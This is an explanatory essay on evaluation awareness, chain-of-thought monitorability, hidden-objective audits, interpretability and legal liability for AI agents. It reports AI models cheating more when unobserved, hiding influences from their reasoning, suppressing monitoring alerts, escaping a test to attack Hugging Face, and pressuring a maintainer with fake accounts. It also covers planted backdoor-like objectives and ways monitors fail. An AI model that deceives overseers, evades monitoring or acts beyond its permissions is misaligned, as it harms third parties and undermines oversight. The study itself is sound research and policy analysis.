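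The other response is to keep the model from knowing what the test measures. Some evidence suggests that this matters for the newest models. *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (peralice, 2026, on LessWrong) reports a quick experiment with a task that tempts models to cheat. Adding one line saying that the task belonged to a benchmark of agent behaviour cut cheating by Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 from 34% to 7%. Cheating by the previous version, Fable 5.1, fell only from 57% to 53%. These figures come from one task, and the author calls the work very tentative.

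But a model that isn't told the purpose of a test may guess it, as the agents that attacked Hugging Face did about their scorer. *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness* (Hsu and Arnesen, 2026) compared how six models handled warnings and restrictions in safety tests and in real use. All six did worse in the tests, and the gaps were largest in the models that most often stated a wrong purpose for the test. Telling a model only that it was being tested made no significant difference. Telling it the right purpose or a wrong one shifted its results substantially, in opposite directions. Hiding the purpose can therefore make a test less accurate, unless the test looks so much like ordinary work that the model has no reason to guess.

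Redwood Research's *Fail safe(r) at alignment by channeling reward-hacking into a "spillway" motivation* tentatively proposes a fallback for when graders remain flawed. Developers would try to ensure that a model that learns to cheat develops a relatively harmless form of reward-seeking rather than something like a desire for long-term power.

Matching the grader to the instructions is the better policy during training, because a model can adapt to its scores even if the grader is secret. Secrecy is more useful for tests that developers keep out of training, as some already do with monitors that read reasoning. The planted-belief experiment is such a test, and it works only while models accept the planted beliefs. Højmark and colleagues are unsure that future models will, since a model that noticed the planting could hide the preferences the test is meant to reveal.

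## Looking inside a model for a hidden objective

Højmark and colleagues could test whether o3 was seeking reward because they already suspected it. Investigators who don't know what objective a model might have usually begin with its chain of thought. But a model can leave an important influence out of its chain of thought even if it hasn't learned to do so from a penalty, and the investigators may then have to examine its activations.

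### What models leave out

Chen and colleagues at Anthropic tested for such omissions in *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025). In this kind of test, researchers add a hint to a question. If the model changes its answer to match the hint but doesn't mention the hint in its chain of thought, the written reasoning has left out something that influenced the answer.

The results depend heavily on the type of hint. *Lie to Me* (2026) describes an experiment in which Cornish and Rogers gave DeepSeek-R1, a reasoning model, 445 logic puzzles. The model acknowledged 94.6% of harmful hints but fewer than 2% of helpful ones. Someone who had tested only harmful hints would have thought its stated reasoning almost complete.

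A model may mention a hint without stating that it followed it. For example, it could note that a user is conservative, then slant its answer without writing that it has decided to. Gema, Rajani and colleagues (2026), in *Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness of Reasoning Models*, therefore looked for a stated decision to tailor the answer. They asked 15 models about matters such as a county board's vote on resettling Afghan refugees, and added a hint about someone's political or moral preferences. The hint was either a plain summary or raw material, such as emails, from which the model had to work out the preference. It arrived in the user's message or through a tool, a command that an agent uses to fetch information.

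Their main measure was how often a clue influenced the answer without the reasoning recording it:

*unstated influence = share of answers that follow the clue × (1 − share of those whose reasoning states the decision)*

If half of the answers follow the clue, and the reasoning states the decision to do so in 60% of those, then 20% of all answers (0.5 × 0.4) follow the clue without the reasoning stating that decision.

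All 15 models stated the decision less often, by 8 to 77 percentage points, when an identically worded clue came through a tool. They also stated it less often when they had to infer the preference. Telling them that someone would monitor their reasoning changed the gap between the two routes by at most 7 points. An AI judge scored the reasoning, and a second judge found more stated decisions for every model, so the gaps are more reliable than the exact rates.

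This is a problem when monitoring agents, because agents get much of their information through tools. Gema and colleagues found that when the clue came through a tool, reading the chain of thought did not detectably help one of their two monitors.

Newer models may also need less written reasoning. Lindsey (2026), in *Interpretability team priorities update*, reports that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning. He also cites OpenAI's finding that GPT-6 Astra's chain of thought is harder to monitor than GPT-5.6 Sol's. These changes are among his reasons for moving Anthropic's interpretability team from long-term theory towards tools for present-day monitoring and investigation.

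### Hunting for a planted secret

Testing whether investigators can uncover a hidden objective requires a model known to have one. Marks and colleagues at Anthropic created such a model for *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (2025), and three of the four teams that investigated it found the objective. A single model is a weak basis for comparing methods, so *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) provides 56 models.

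The researchers trained copies of Llama 3.3 70B, a model anyone can download, to have one of 14 behaviours, such as flattery, opposition to AI regulation or a secret geopolitical loyalty. Half the copies learned from conversations that demonstrated the behaviour. The other half learned from 40,000 invented documents describing evaluations in which the model had shown it. The researchers then trained all the copies not to confess, using a weaker or a stronger method. An AI investigator, Claude Haiku 4.5, questioned each copy and made ten guesses about its behaviour, succeeding if any guess was right.

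| Help given to the investigator, besides ordinary chat | Success rate |
|---|---|
| None | 35.5% |
| A second model writes many passages for the suspect to continue as plain text | 58.0% |
| A second model sets up many conversations in which the suspect writes the user's next message | 53.2% |
| A second model writes many openings that the suspect must use for its answers | 51.6% |
| A tool that changes the suspect's activations to make it more honest | 22.3% |

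The three most successful methods don't require access to the model's internals. The model learned to hide its secret when answering as an assistant, so it may reveal it when continuing plain text or writing the user's message. Writing the start of the model's answer for it can also elicit a response it would otherwise avoid. Marks and colleagues had already used two of these techniques, plain-text continuation and writing the user's message, but without a second model to produce the prompts.

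Tools that read or alter activations helped less. On copies trained on documents and given the weaker training against confessing, five such tools raised the average success rate from 40.2% to 46.9%. They made almost no difference on copies trained on conversations. Plain-text continuation reached 86.6% on the first group, probably because a model trained on written descriptions of its behaviour can be led to repeat them. Its advantage largely disappeared on copies trained on conversations and given the stronger training against confessing.

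Interpretability may be more useful than these figures suggest. Sheshadri and colleagues found that the investigator sometimes underused a tool, mistook noise for evidence, or failed to form a hypothesis from good evidence. A more capable investigator than Haiku 4.5 might do better with the same readings.

Behavioural audits also depend partly on what the model writes. In *How to train your model organism* (2026), investigators who could not look inside the models succeeded more often when a model openly used its planted bias in its chain of thought (the correlation was 0.79). Internal tools would be most valuable for models that do not openly use the bias there, but the researchers found a similar pattern when investigators had different sets of tools.

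### From a concept to an intention

A common tool for examining a model's internals is the sparse autoencoder, a second network that translates the model's activations into a short list of "features". In a 2024 study of Claude 3 Sonnet, the largest autoencoder had 34 million possible features, of which about 100 were active at a time. One feature responded to mentions of the Golden Gate Bridge, and when the researchers amplified it, the model talked about the bridge constantly.

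A list of active features is not necessarily a list of thoughts. *Section 4a*, a summary of Anthropic's assessment of Claude Mythos Preview, describes the model ending every user's evaluation jobs when someone had asked it to end one, and posting confidential code publicly. It reports that features associated with concealment and strategic manipulation were active during this misconduct, and concludes that the model "was aware its actions were deceptive".

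That conclusion skips several steps, which the philosopher Chalmers (2025) sets out in *Propositional Interpretability in Artificial Intelligence*. A feature may show that a concept such as *kill* or *humans* is active, but a model could combine those two concepts into different propositions, such as "kill humans" or "don't kill humans". It could also believe a proposition, want it to be true, or suppose it for the sake of argument. Philosophers call these propositional attitudes.

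The mental states in the *Model Penal Code* are mostly attitudes of this kind. The officer who searched Diaz's car had the concept of hidden drugs in mind, as a smuggler would, but he had not known the drugs were there when she drove up and did not want to import them.

A feature may not represent a concept. Chalmers points out that a feature labelled "sycophancy" is active when a model flatters people, which a model can do without having the concept of flattery. A "concealment" feature might be active because the model intends to hide something, because its behaviour resembles hiding, or because it is considering whether somebody would object. Anthropic was "fairly confident" that Mythos Preview was using unwanted means to do its users' tasks and had no hidden goal.

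### Changing the feature

Chalmers distinguishes two kinds of evidence about what a pattern inside a model represents. Information is evidence about what activates the pattern, and use is evidence about what the pattern causes. Investigators can test use by changing the pattern and watching what the model does.

Kenneth Li and colleagues did this with a network trained to play the board game Othello. They trained a probe, a small classifier that reads activations, to tell whether a square held a black or a white piece. They then changed the network's activations from the pattern for a black piece on square e4 to the pattern for a white one, and the network chose moves that suited a white piece there. The change in moves is much better evidence than the probe's reading alone that the network believed something about the square, in the functional sense.

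A successful intervention can still mislead. Other researchers edited a language model so that it placed the Eiffel Tower in Rome, and the model began advising people to fly there to see the tower. But when a different group tested this kind of edit with a sentence beginning "Rome has a tower called", the model did not supply the name. A person who believed the tower was in Rome could have said where it was and also completed that sentence.

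The same method could test whether an agent that deletes the one test its program fails intends to cheat. Suppose a feature for hiding failure is active during the deletion. If investigators suppress the feature and the agent still deletes the test, the feature probably did not cause the deletion. If the agent stops, and amplifying the feature makes it delete other failing tests, the case that it intended to cheat is much stronger. The investigators would also need to suppress unrelated features by a similar amount, because any large disturbance might stop an agent from carrying out a plan.

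Anthropic has studied whether models behave well only because they suspect they are being tested. Yalvaçer's *An In-Depth Analysis of the Claude Mythos System Card* describes how researchers looked for this suspicion in a model's activations, even when the model didn't mention it, then suppressed it and checked whether the model's behaviour changed. Suppressing it increased deceptive behaviour, which is some evidence that the suspicion had been restraining the model.

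### A log of thoughts

Chalmers's long-term goal is "thought logging", a system that would record a model's important attitudes as it works. In his chess example, the log shows the program's goal of winning, its 80% confidence that a certain queen move will win, its goal of making that move, and then the move. If an agent deleted a test, a log like this would nearly settle whether it acted with purpose or knowledge.

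Each existing method supplies only part of such a log. Sparse autoencoders can list concepts nobody thought to look for, but are poor at showing how concepts combine. Probes can detect whole propositions, but someone usually has to choose each proposition in advance and know when it is true. Probes also work better for beliefs than for goals. A chain of thought is already in sentences and often includes goals and probabilities, but it may be unfaithful or incomplete.

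In the 1970s, the philosophers Donald Davidson and David Lewis each asked how to work out a person's beliefs and desires. Davidson used behaviour alone, much as jurors must. Lewis assumed access to every physical fact about the person, which nobody has in practice. Developers are much closer to Lewis's position because they can record nearly everything a model computes. But they still have no complete theory of which computations amount to a belief or a desire, so full access does not by itself reveal a model's intentions.

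### Legible neurons

A model's layers contain many small units called neurons, each of which adds a fixed pattern to the activations with varying strength. Researchers long believed that a single neuron mixed unrelated concepts. The best-known example is a neuron in an image model that responded to both cat faces and the fronts of cars. Researchers built sparse autoencoders largely to separate the mixed concepts.

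Several studies in 2026 challenged this view. In January, *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (Arora, Wu and colleagues, 2026) showed that researchers can describe a model's computations as compactly with neurons as with autoencoder features. In October, Cammarata estimated in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* that roughly 90% of "neuron poles" (the positive or negative side of a neuron's activity) in the language model Qwen3-32B have one main job. About 7% have two related jobs, and he could not yet explain 2–4%. He considers the 90% figure a rough guide because it depends on how many weak responses one includes and on what counts as one job.

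Anthropic published supporting evidence in November. In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, Shone and Dunlap (2026) found that a neuron contributed two unrelated concepts at once in about 1% or fewer of the cases they sampled. They looked at both what activates neurons and what neurons add to the model's output, which corresponds to Chalmers's distinction between information and use. For example, one neuron was active for the password-cracking tool John the Ripper and for the Gospel writer John. It adds the word "John" in both cases, which connects two seemingly unrelated uses.

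An investigator might understand every neuron in a model and still struggle to explain a single prediction, because each prediction can depend on so many of them. *LLMs are not already clean, part 1* (inneratom-ai, 2026) measured how many neurons 23 models needed at each token to keep their predictions almost unchanged. Larger models needed more neurons, though a smaller share of their total. The largest Gemma 3 model needed about twenty times as many as the smallest.

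*Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026) reports that comparing a model's neurons before and after extra training helped an auditor find behaviours that the training had added. This method requires a copy of the model from before the training. It also mainly makes it easier to read a model's concepts, and a neuron that adds "John" does not show what the model believes about John or wants from him.

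### Whether Mythos 5 thought its targets were real

A revealing 2026 audit of a production model centred on what the model believed. In July the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) asked Claude Mythos 5 to retrieve a protected piece of data from a simulated network, with internet access deliberately switched on. In nine of 43 runs, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026), the model took unsanctioned actions that affected real people and organisations. In the worst case, described in AISI's *Investigating alignment failures in AISI’s incident* (2026), it submitted malicious code to a software project and created fake accounts to pressure the maintainer into accepting it. The attempt caused no real-world harm.

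The model had reasoned that the people it was targeting were part of the simulation. If it believed this, it had made a mistake of fact, as Morissette said he had about the bomb casings. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) covers four other incidents in which Claude models had better grounds for such a belief. Testers had told them they were in a simulation without internet access, but had connected them to the internet by mistake.

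Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, recreated AISI's test as a simulation and ran the model again, which Wijk and colleagues could not do with OpenAI's research model. Mythos 5 again frequently concluded that its targets were simulated, and gave invalid reasons for thinking so. It also frequently attacked in situations where it said, when asked directly, that attacking would harm real people. Models from other companies behaved similarly, but the problem was particularly prominent in Mythos 5.

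The model may have known that the people were real and written an excuse. Or it may have had no settled belief about whether they were real, and judged the question differently while attacking than when asked. Chalmers suggests the second interpretation for models whose answers change with the prompt. Being asked could itself have made the model consider something it had ignored while working.

An intervention could help decide between these explanations. Researchers could train a probe on cases where they know whether the model is dealing with real or simulated people, then read it during an attack. If the probe indicated "real" and the model attacked anyway, its stated reason would look like an excuse. If strengthening the pattern for "real" stopped the attack, the model's belief about its targets would seem to have affected its behavior.

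Järviniemi and colleagues recommend that evaluators treat harmful behaviour as important evidence of misalignment even when the model's reasoning describes the setting as simulated. This is sensible because a model that can conclude on bad grounds that its victims are imaginary may do the same outside a test.

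## Liability when a model's reasoning cannot be read

In September 2026, two months after the attack on Hugging Face, safety researchers began to worry that OpenAI's next model would write down less of its reasoning. The Information's *OpenAI Technique in ‘Astra’ Model Sparks Security Concerns* reported, citing an anonymous source, that the model, GPT-6 Astra, used a technique called recurrent depth.

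An ordinary Transformer runs through its layers once per token, so it has to write out a result from its late layers before it can build on it. A model with recurrent depth, also called a looped transformer, runs some of its layers more than once before it writes each token. For example, a hypothetical model with 100 layers that runs 50 of them twice gets 150 successive steps per token. This makes a smaller, cheaper model more capable, but some intermediate results that it would otherwise have written out may exist only as numbers inside the model.

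Ryan Greenblatt, one of the three Hugging Face investigators, thought that the news, if true, "may be the single worst development for AI security/safety to date" (Hashim, 2026, *What’s neuralese and why is everyone so concerned about it?*). Peter Wildeford of the AI Policy Network, a think tank, raised a more practical objection, pointing out that reading chains of thought had been one of the only ways to work out what happened at Hugging Face (Kahn, 2026, *Why are AI safety experts alarmed*). Several researchers worried less about Astra itself than about competitors copying the technique and taking it further.

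Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, replied that Astra's depth was "within a factor of two of GPT-4", a 2023 model that could do little before it had to write. If a problem needs ten times as many successive steps as GPT-4 could take, a model with twice GPT-4's depth still has to write down intermediate work at least four times. But depth limits only the number of steps, and a better model may accomplish more in each. According to OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), tests by the UK AI Security Institute suggested that, without writing any reasoning, Astra could do tasks about ten times as long as earlier models could.

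OpenAI's own measurements show that Astra is harder to monitor than its predecessor, but not that recurrent depth is the reason. Hashim notes that Pachocki did not deny using the technique, and Kahn reports that OpenAI researchers described limiting it to keep the reasoning legible. Yet on 5 December, *Hillclimbing perplexity is bad for chain-of-thought monitorability* (draganover, 2026) still called Astra only "reportedly" a looped transformer. Pachocki had also predicted that monitoring would get harder for reasons unrelated to architecture. In November, however, Pachocki and colleagues found that some architectural changes help models reason without text.

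### What OpenAI measured

OpenAI had a second model read Astra's reasoning and answer questions about what Astra had done. This monitor generally did worse than it had with GPT-5.6 Sol, mostly because Astra wrote less reasoning and sometimes wrote almost none. When Astra wrote at length, most of the difference disappeared.

Astra's wording was sometimes less revealing too. In programming tasks that gave the models an incentive to bypass a restriction, Sol tended to write that it was bypassing it, while Astra often described the same workaround as ordinary code cleanup. OpenAI did not treat this as proof of deliberate concealment. Still, a court deciding whether a model knew it was breaking a rule would learn much more from Sol's wording.

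Astra also has far more control over what it writes while reasoning than Sol or the older GPT-5.5. OpenAI told models to follow rules in their reasoning, such as using only lowercase letters. For chains of thought of about 1,000 tokens, Astra complied 60.9% of the time, Sol 16.1% and GPT-5.5 1.7%. When told to think about anything except the question, Astra described sunlight on a wooden desk and then answered correctly. OpenAI is "quite confident" that architecture does not explain the increase, but is still investigating what does. It found no sign that Astra could hide reasoning it needed inside unrelated text, so misconduct that requires extensive reasoning should still be detectable in the chain of thought.

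Astra received 34 serious flags and Sol received 73 in a simulation of 54,218 coding tasks from inside OpenAI. Astra, which OpenAI released, therefore seems to misbehave less often than Sol but leaves poorer evidence when it does.

A model's written reasoning can still be good evidence of what it knew. The UK AI Security Institute gave Astra difficult hacking tests in a simulation that appeared to have internet access. Astra took malicious actions outside the test in 60 of 499 runs when its instructions did not mention the internet, and in 2 of 500 when they more clearly ruled out using it. It often asked the user for permission, but sometimes went ahead after receiving only automated replies. In some of those cases, it had recognised in its reasoning that the replies were automated, which is close to a written record of knowing that nobody had agreed.

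In 2025, Korbak, Pachocki and colleagues asked developers to evaluate and report their models' monitorability and to consider how their decisions affect it. Constantin (2026) reports in *Astra appears to think without showing its work* that the European Union's code of practice turns the request for evaluation and reporting into a filing to the AI Office, the EU's AI regulator. This duty to report gives the regulator early warning of a decline in monitorability but does not require developers to prevent it.

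### If a claim depends on what the agents intended

In *Suspicious Minds* (2026), Cullen O'Keefe and Christoph Winter argue that AI whose reasoning nobody can monitor undermines accountability, and that developers must not make their systems more capable if doing so means they can no longer scrutinise them. They call the Hugging Face attack a "conspiracy" and list other incidents from 2026, including one in which Anthropic's agents sent a false tip to a real police department.

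In criminal law, a conspiracy requires an agreement. Hundreds of agents reading the same message board might attack the same target without agreeing to anything. In the sample of 100 agents that Wijk and colleagues studied, 25 cited as a motive either an assignment from another agent or a division of labour, which is evidence of agreement in a functional sense. Without the agents' reasoning, an investigator would have to infer an agreement from messages and timing.

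Nobody can prosecute an AI agent, so its state of mind would matter mainly in a claim against the company behind it. Suppose Hugging Face sued OpenAI under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, the main federal hacking statute, which covers anyone who "intentionally accesses a computer without authorization". No public evidence suggests that anyone at OpenAI intended the break-in, so Hugging Face would have to persuade a court to attribute the agents' intention to the company. Courts may attribute an employee's intention to his employer, but whether they can do the same with software is unsettled.

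If it did work, Hugging Face would have to show that the agents probably meant to enter its systems and knew they had no permission. The agents' reasoning would help a great deal, since some had written that they were authorized to attack only the test's own server. If the agents had written nothing, their use of stolen credentials would still be strong evidence, but the claim would be much weaker if OpenAI argued that they thought Hugging Face was part of the test, as Claude Mythos 5 apparently thought its targets were.

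Under this rule, a developer that keeps readable records may be supplying evidence against itself. The records could also clear it, for example by showing that an agent made an honest mistake, but a developer that expects them to hurt it more often than they help has a reason to prefer a model that writes down little of its reasoning. The developer also chooses the model's design, so even before anyone is harmed, it can influence how much evidence there will be. This supports O'Keefe and Winter's thesis, at least for claims that depend on an agent's intentions.

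The doctrine of wilful blindness would apply to few such companies. A developer that adopts recurrent depth to save money has an ordinary commercial reason and is not avoiding confirmation of any particular fact.

### Agents without intentions

In their 2024 essay *The Law of AI Is the Law of Risky Agents Without Intentions*, Yale law professors Ian Ayres and Jack Balkin start from the premise that current AI systems do not have intentions as people do. If liability required intention, a company might escape it by replacing an employee with a program. Ayres and Balkin would instead apply objective standards, which compare conduct with what the law expects regardless of what anyone was thinking, and hold responsible the people and organisations that design, deploy and use the system.

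One such standard treats an actor as intending the reasonable and foreseeable consequences of its actions. This closely resembles the presumption the judge used at Sandstrom's trial, but the objection there was that a criminal defendant could be convicted without proof of intent beyond a reasonable doubt. A civil claim against a company does not require that level of proof. Other objective standards require reasonable care, or impose liability even on actors who took it.

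The proposal does not depend on the premise, which is open to dispute because the agents at Hugging Face had goals and beliefs in the functional sense. Someone who thinks the agents intended the attack can still prefer to judge OpenAI by what a careful developer would have done.

In a negligence claim, Hugging Face would have to prove that OpenAI failed to take reasonable care and that this caused the damage. The agents' motives would matter little compared with evidence about goals and design. OpenAI had trained the research model to be persistent and to work with other agents, had given it tasks that were sometimes impossible, and had left a route out of the test environment. A court could find fault in that combination without reading the model's chains of thought.

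The agents' motive would still affect which precautions were worth taking. If they mainly wanted to understand the scorer, OpenAI could hardly be at fault for failing to protect the answers better.

American courts sometimes decide whether a precaution was required with a formula that Judge Learned Hand set out in *United States v. Carroll Towing Co.* (1947), a case about a runaway barge. In a slightly adapted form:

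*a careful person takes a precaution if its cost < the reduction in the chance of harm × the size of the harm*

Suppose a test has a 1% chance of causing a $50 million break-in, an expected loss of $500,000. A monitor that reads the agents' reasoning costs $200,000 and would stop 60% of such break-ins. It would prevent an average of $300,000 in losses, which is more than it costs, so leaving it out is negligent. If the developer switches to a model that writes out less of its reasoning, and the same monitor stops only 30% of break-ins, it would prevent an average of only $150,000 in losses. That is less than the monitor costs, so leaving it out is no longer negligent.

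An objective standard can therefore also reward developers for using unreadable models, if a court looks only at the decision not to monitor. The court can avoid this by also asking whether it was reasonable to run such a model on a dangerous test. The developer would then have to defend its choice of model, but could point to other safeguards. Isolating the test from the internet works no matter how little the agents write, and OpenAI found that monitors that could see Astra's actions caught sabotage much better than those that read only its reasoning.

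The claimant could argue that the developer should have made the model more readable. Bakker and Anwar found that their training method also made unsafe answers easier to predict in models whose reasoning had not deteriorated. This is some evidence that a precaution was feasible, though nobody has shown that the method works on a model like Astra.

### California's suit

On 16 November 2026 California sued OpenAI over the attack. The state's case is closer to Ayres and Balkin's approach than to a claim about what the agents intended. The Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* alleges that the attack was "entirely foreseeable" because OpenAI tested models it knew to be dangerous in a flawed environment without proper oversight. It dismisses talk of "rogue" AI as science fiction.

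The state is suing under the Unfair Competition Law and for public nuisance. Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026) explains that the law prohibits unlawful, unfair or fraudulent business practices, while public nuisance concerns interference with rights that a community shares. California courts do not require proof of intent to deceive under the Unfair Competition Law, so the state can succeed by showing that OpenAI's assurances about monitoring and secure testing were likely to mislead the public. The nuisance claim requires a substantial and unreasonable interference with a public right, which may be harder to show because the July attack mainly affected one company. But the state also alleges attacks on other targets, including foreign government databases of health information.

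Neither claim requires the state to prove what an agent was thinking. What people at OpenAI knew matters more. According to the complaint, the company "ignored or missed signs" in the preceding weeks that agents had escaped the test environment. If staff saw the signs and ignored them, they were at least reckless, but if they missed them, they were at most negligent unless they had avoided looking. OpenAI's records contained the agents' reasoning, but storing a file that nobody has read does not by itself give a company knowledge of its contents.

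The state also alleges that OpenAI's models "do not behave predictably", which seems to conflict with the claim that the attack was foreseeable. The two are compatible if only the general kind of harm has to be foreseeable. Someone who lets an aggressive dog loose in a park cannot predict whom it will bite, but can foresee that it might bite someone. The argument is weaker the more unusual the agents' behaviour was. Few people would have predicted a message board with about 1,200 members, but OpenAI could have foreseen that agents trained to hack might attack something outside the test.

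Part of the case against OpenAI comes from its own publications. Henry (2026), in *Unread, Not Unreadable*, points out that OpenAI was not running monitoring in this test, so monitoring did not fail. The company also estimates that its present system would have raised the alarm in time, which comes close to admitting that a workable precaution existed. It would be much harder to fault OpenAI for not reading the agents' activations. Henry notes that Google DeepMind's interpretability team had written in 2025 that most existing techniques struggle with long tasks by agents in complex environments.

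California's evidence code may limit how the state uses this evidence. The code bars using a defendant's safety improvements after an accident to prove negligence, because lawmakers did not want to discourage repairs. It is less clear whether the rule covers a published estimate of what the improvement would have achieved.

*California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack* (Boone, 2026) reports that the state also relies on an October disclosure in which OpenAI described agents inside the company suppressing monitoring alerts. Other developers will notice that OpenAI's candour is being used against it in court. But secrecy also carries legal risk. The state alleges that OpenAI admitted losing control of agents more than 80 times during testing, while according to Xinhua it had publicly disclosed only 27 incidents. In its complaint, the state also accuses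 the company of answering subpoenas with little more than public information and redacted messages.

OpenAI's spokesperson, Drew Pusateri, told Boone that the suit appears to single the company out over a challenge that every major AI lab has identified. Common practice is relevant to whether a company took reasonable care, but it does not decide the question. In *The T.J. Hooper* (1932), tugboats without working radios missed broadcast forecasts of a storm and lost their barges in it. Few tug owners supplied radios, but Judge Learned Hand still held the owners liable, reasoning that a whole industry may be too slow to adopt a useful device.

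The state asks for $2,500 per violation from each of two defendants. If a court counted each of the 80 losses of control as one violation, the combined penalty would be $400,000, a trivial sum for OpenAI. The state's requests for court-ordered changes and the surrender of profits matter far more. No court has ruled on the state's allegations.

### Making the developer pay for opacity

In a 2018 article on AI and the failure of intent, the lawyer Yavar Bathaee proposed a sliding scale. When people can understand an AI system and supervise it closely, courts would apply the ordinary requirements of intent and causation. The less transparent and supervised the system is, the less the claimant would have to prove. If a claim depends on proving the agents' intentions, a developer has an incentive to use a less readable model. The sliding scale would reverse that incentive, because a less readable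 model would make the developer easier to sue. But transparency is hard to measure, because Astra's reasoning is harder to read than Sol's while its actions are somewhat easier to interpret.

The European Union has adopted a version of this idea for defective products. Its revised Product Liability Directive covers software placed on the market after 9 December 2026. A court must presume that a product was defective if the company fails to disclose relevant evidence the court has ordered it to produce, or if technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult and the claimant has shown that a defect is likely. The company can rebut either presumption. Montana could not put the burden of proof on Sandstrom, but the directive puts it on a company that built the system and holds the records.

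The directive would not have helped Hugging Face, because it compensates only individuals and because OpenAI never put its research model on the market. The directive may also be harsh on a careful developer whose system is hard for anyone to explain, just as defendants who must prove duress may go to prison because they cannot document a real threat.

### Chains of thought in court

No court appears to have relied on a model's chain of thought to prove a mental state. The rule against hearsay, which generally excludes statements made outside court, may not be much of an obstacle to doing so. Under the federal rules, only a person can make a hearsay statement. For that reason, a federal appeals court in 2015 admitted a map marker that Google Earth had generated automatically.

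Reliability would be harder to establish. A party offering the Hugging Face transcripts would have to address the false results that agents inserted into about 7% of them, and would probably need an expert to explain how faithful the agents' reasoning was. In a criminal case, Rule 704(b) would bar that expert from telling jurors what the defendant intended, but probably not what the agent intended, because the agent would not be the defendant.
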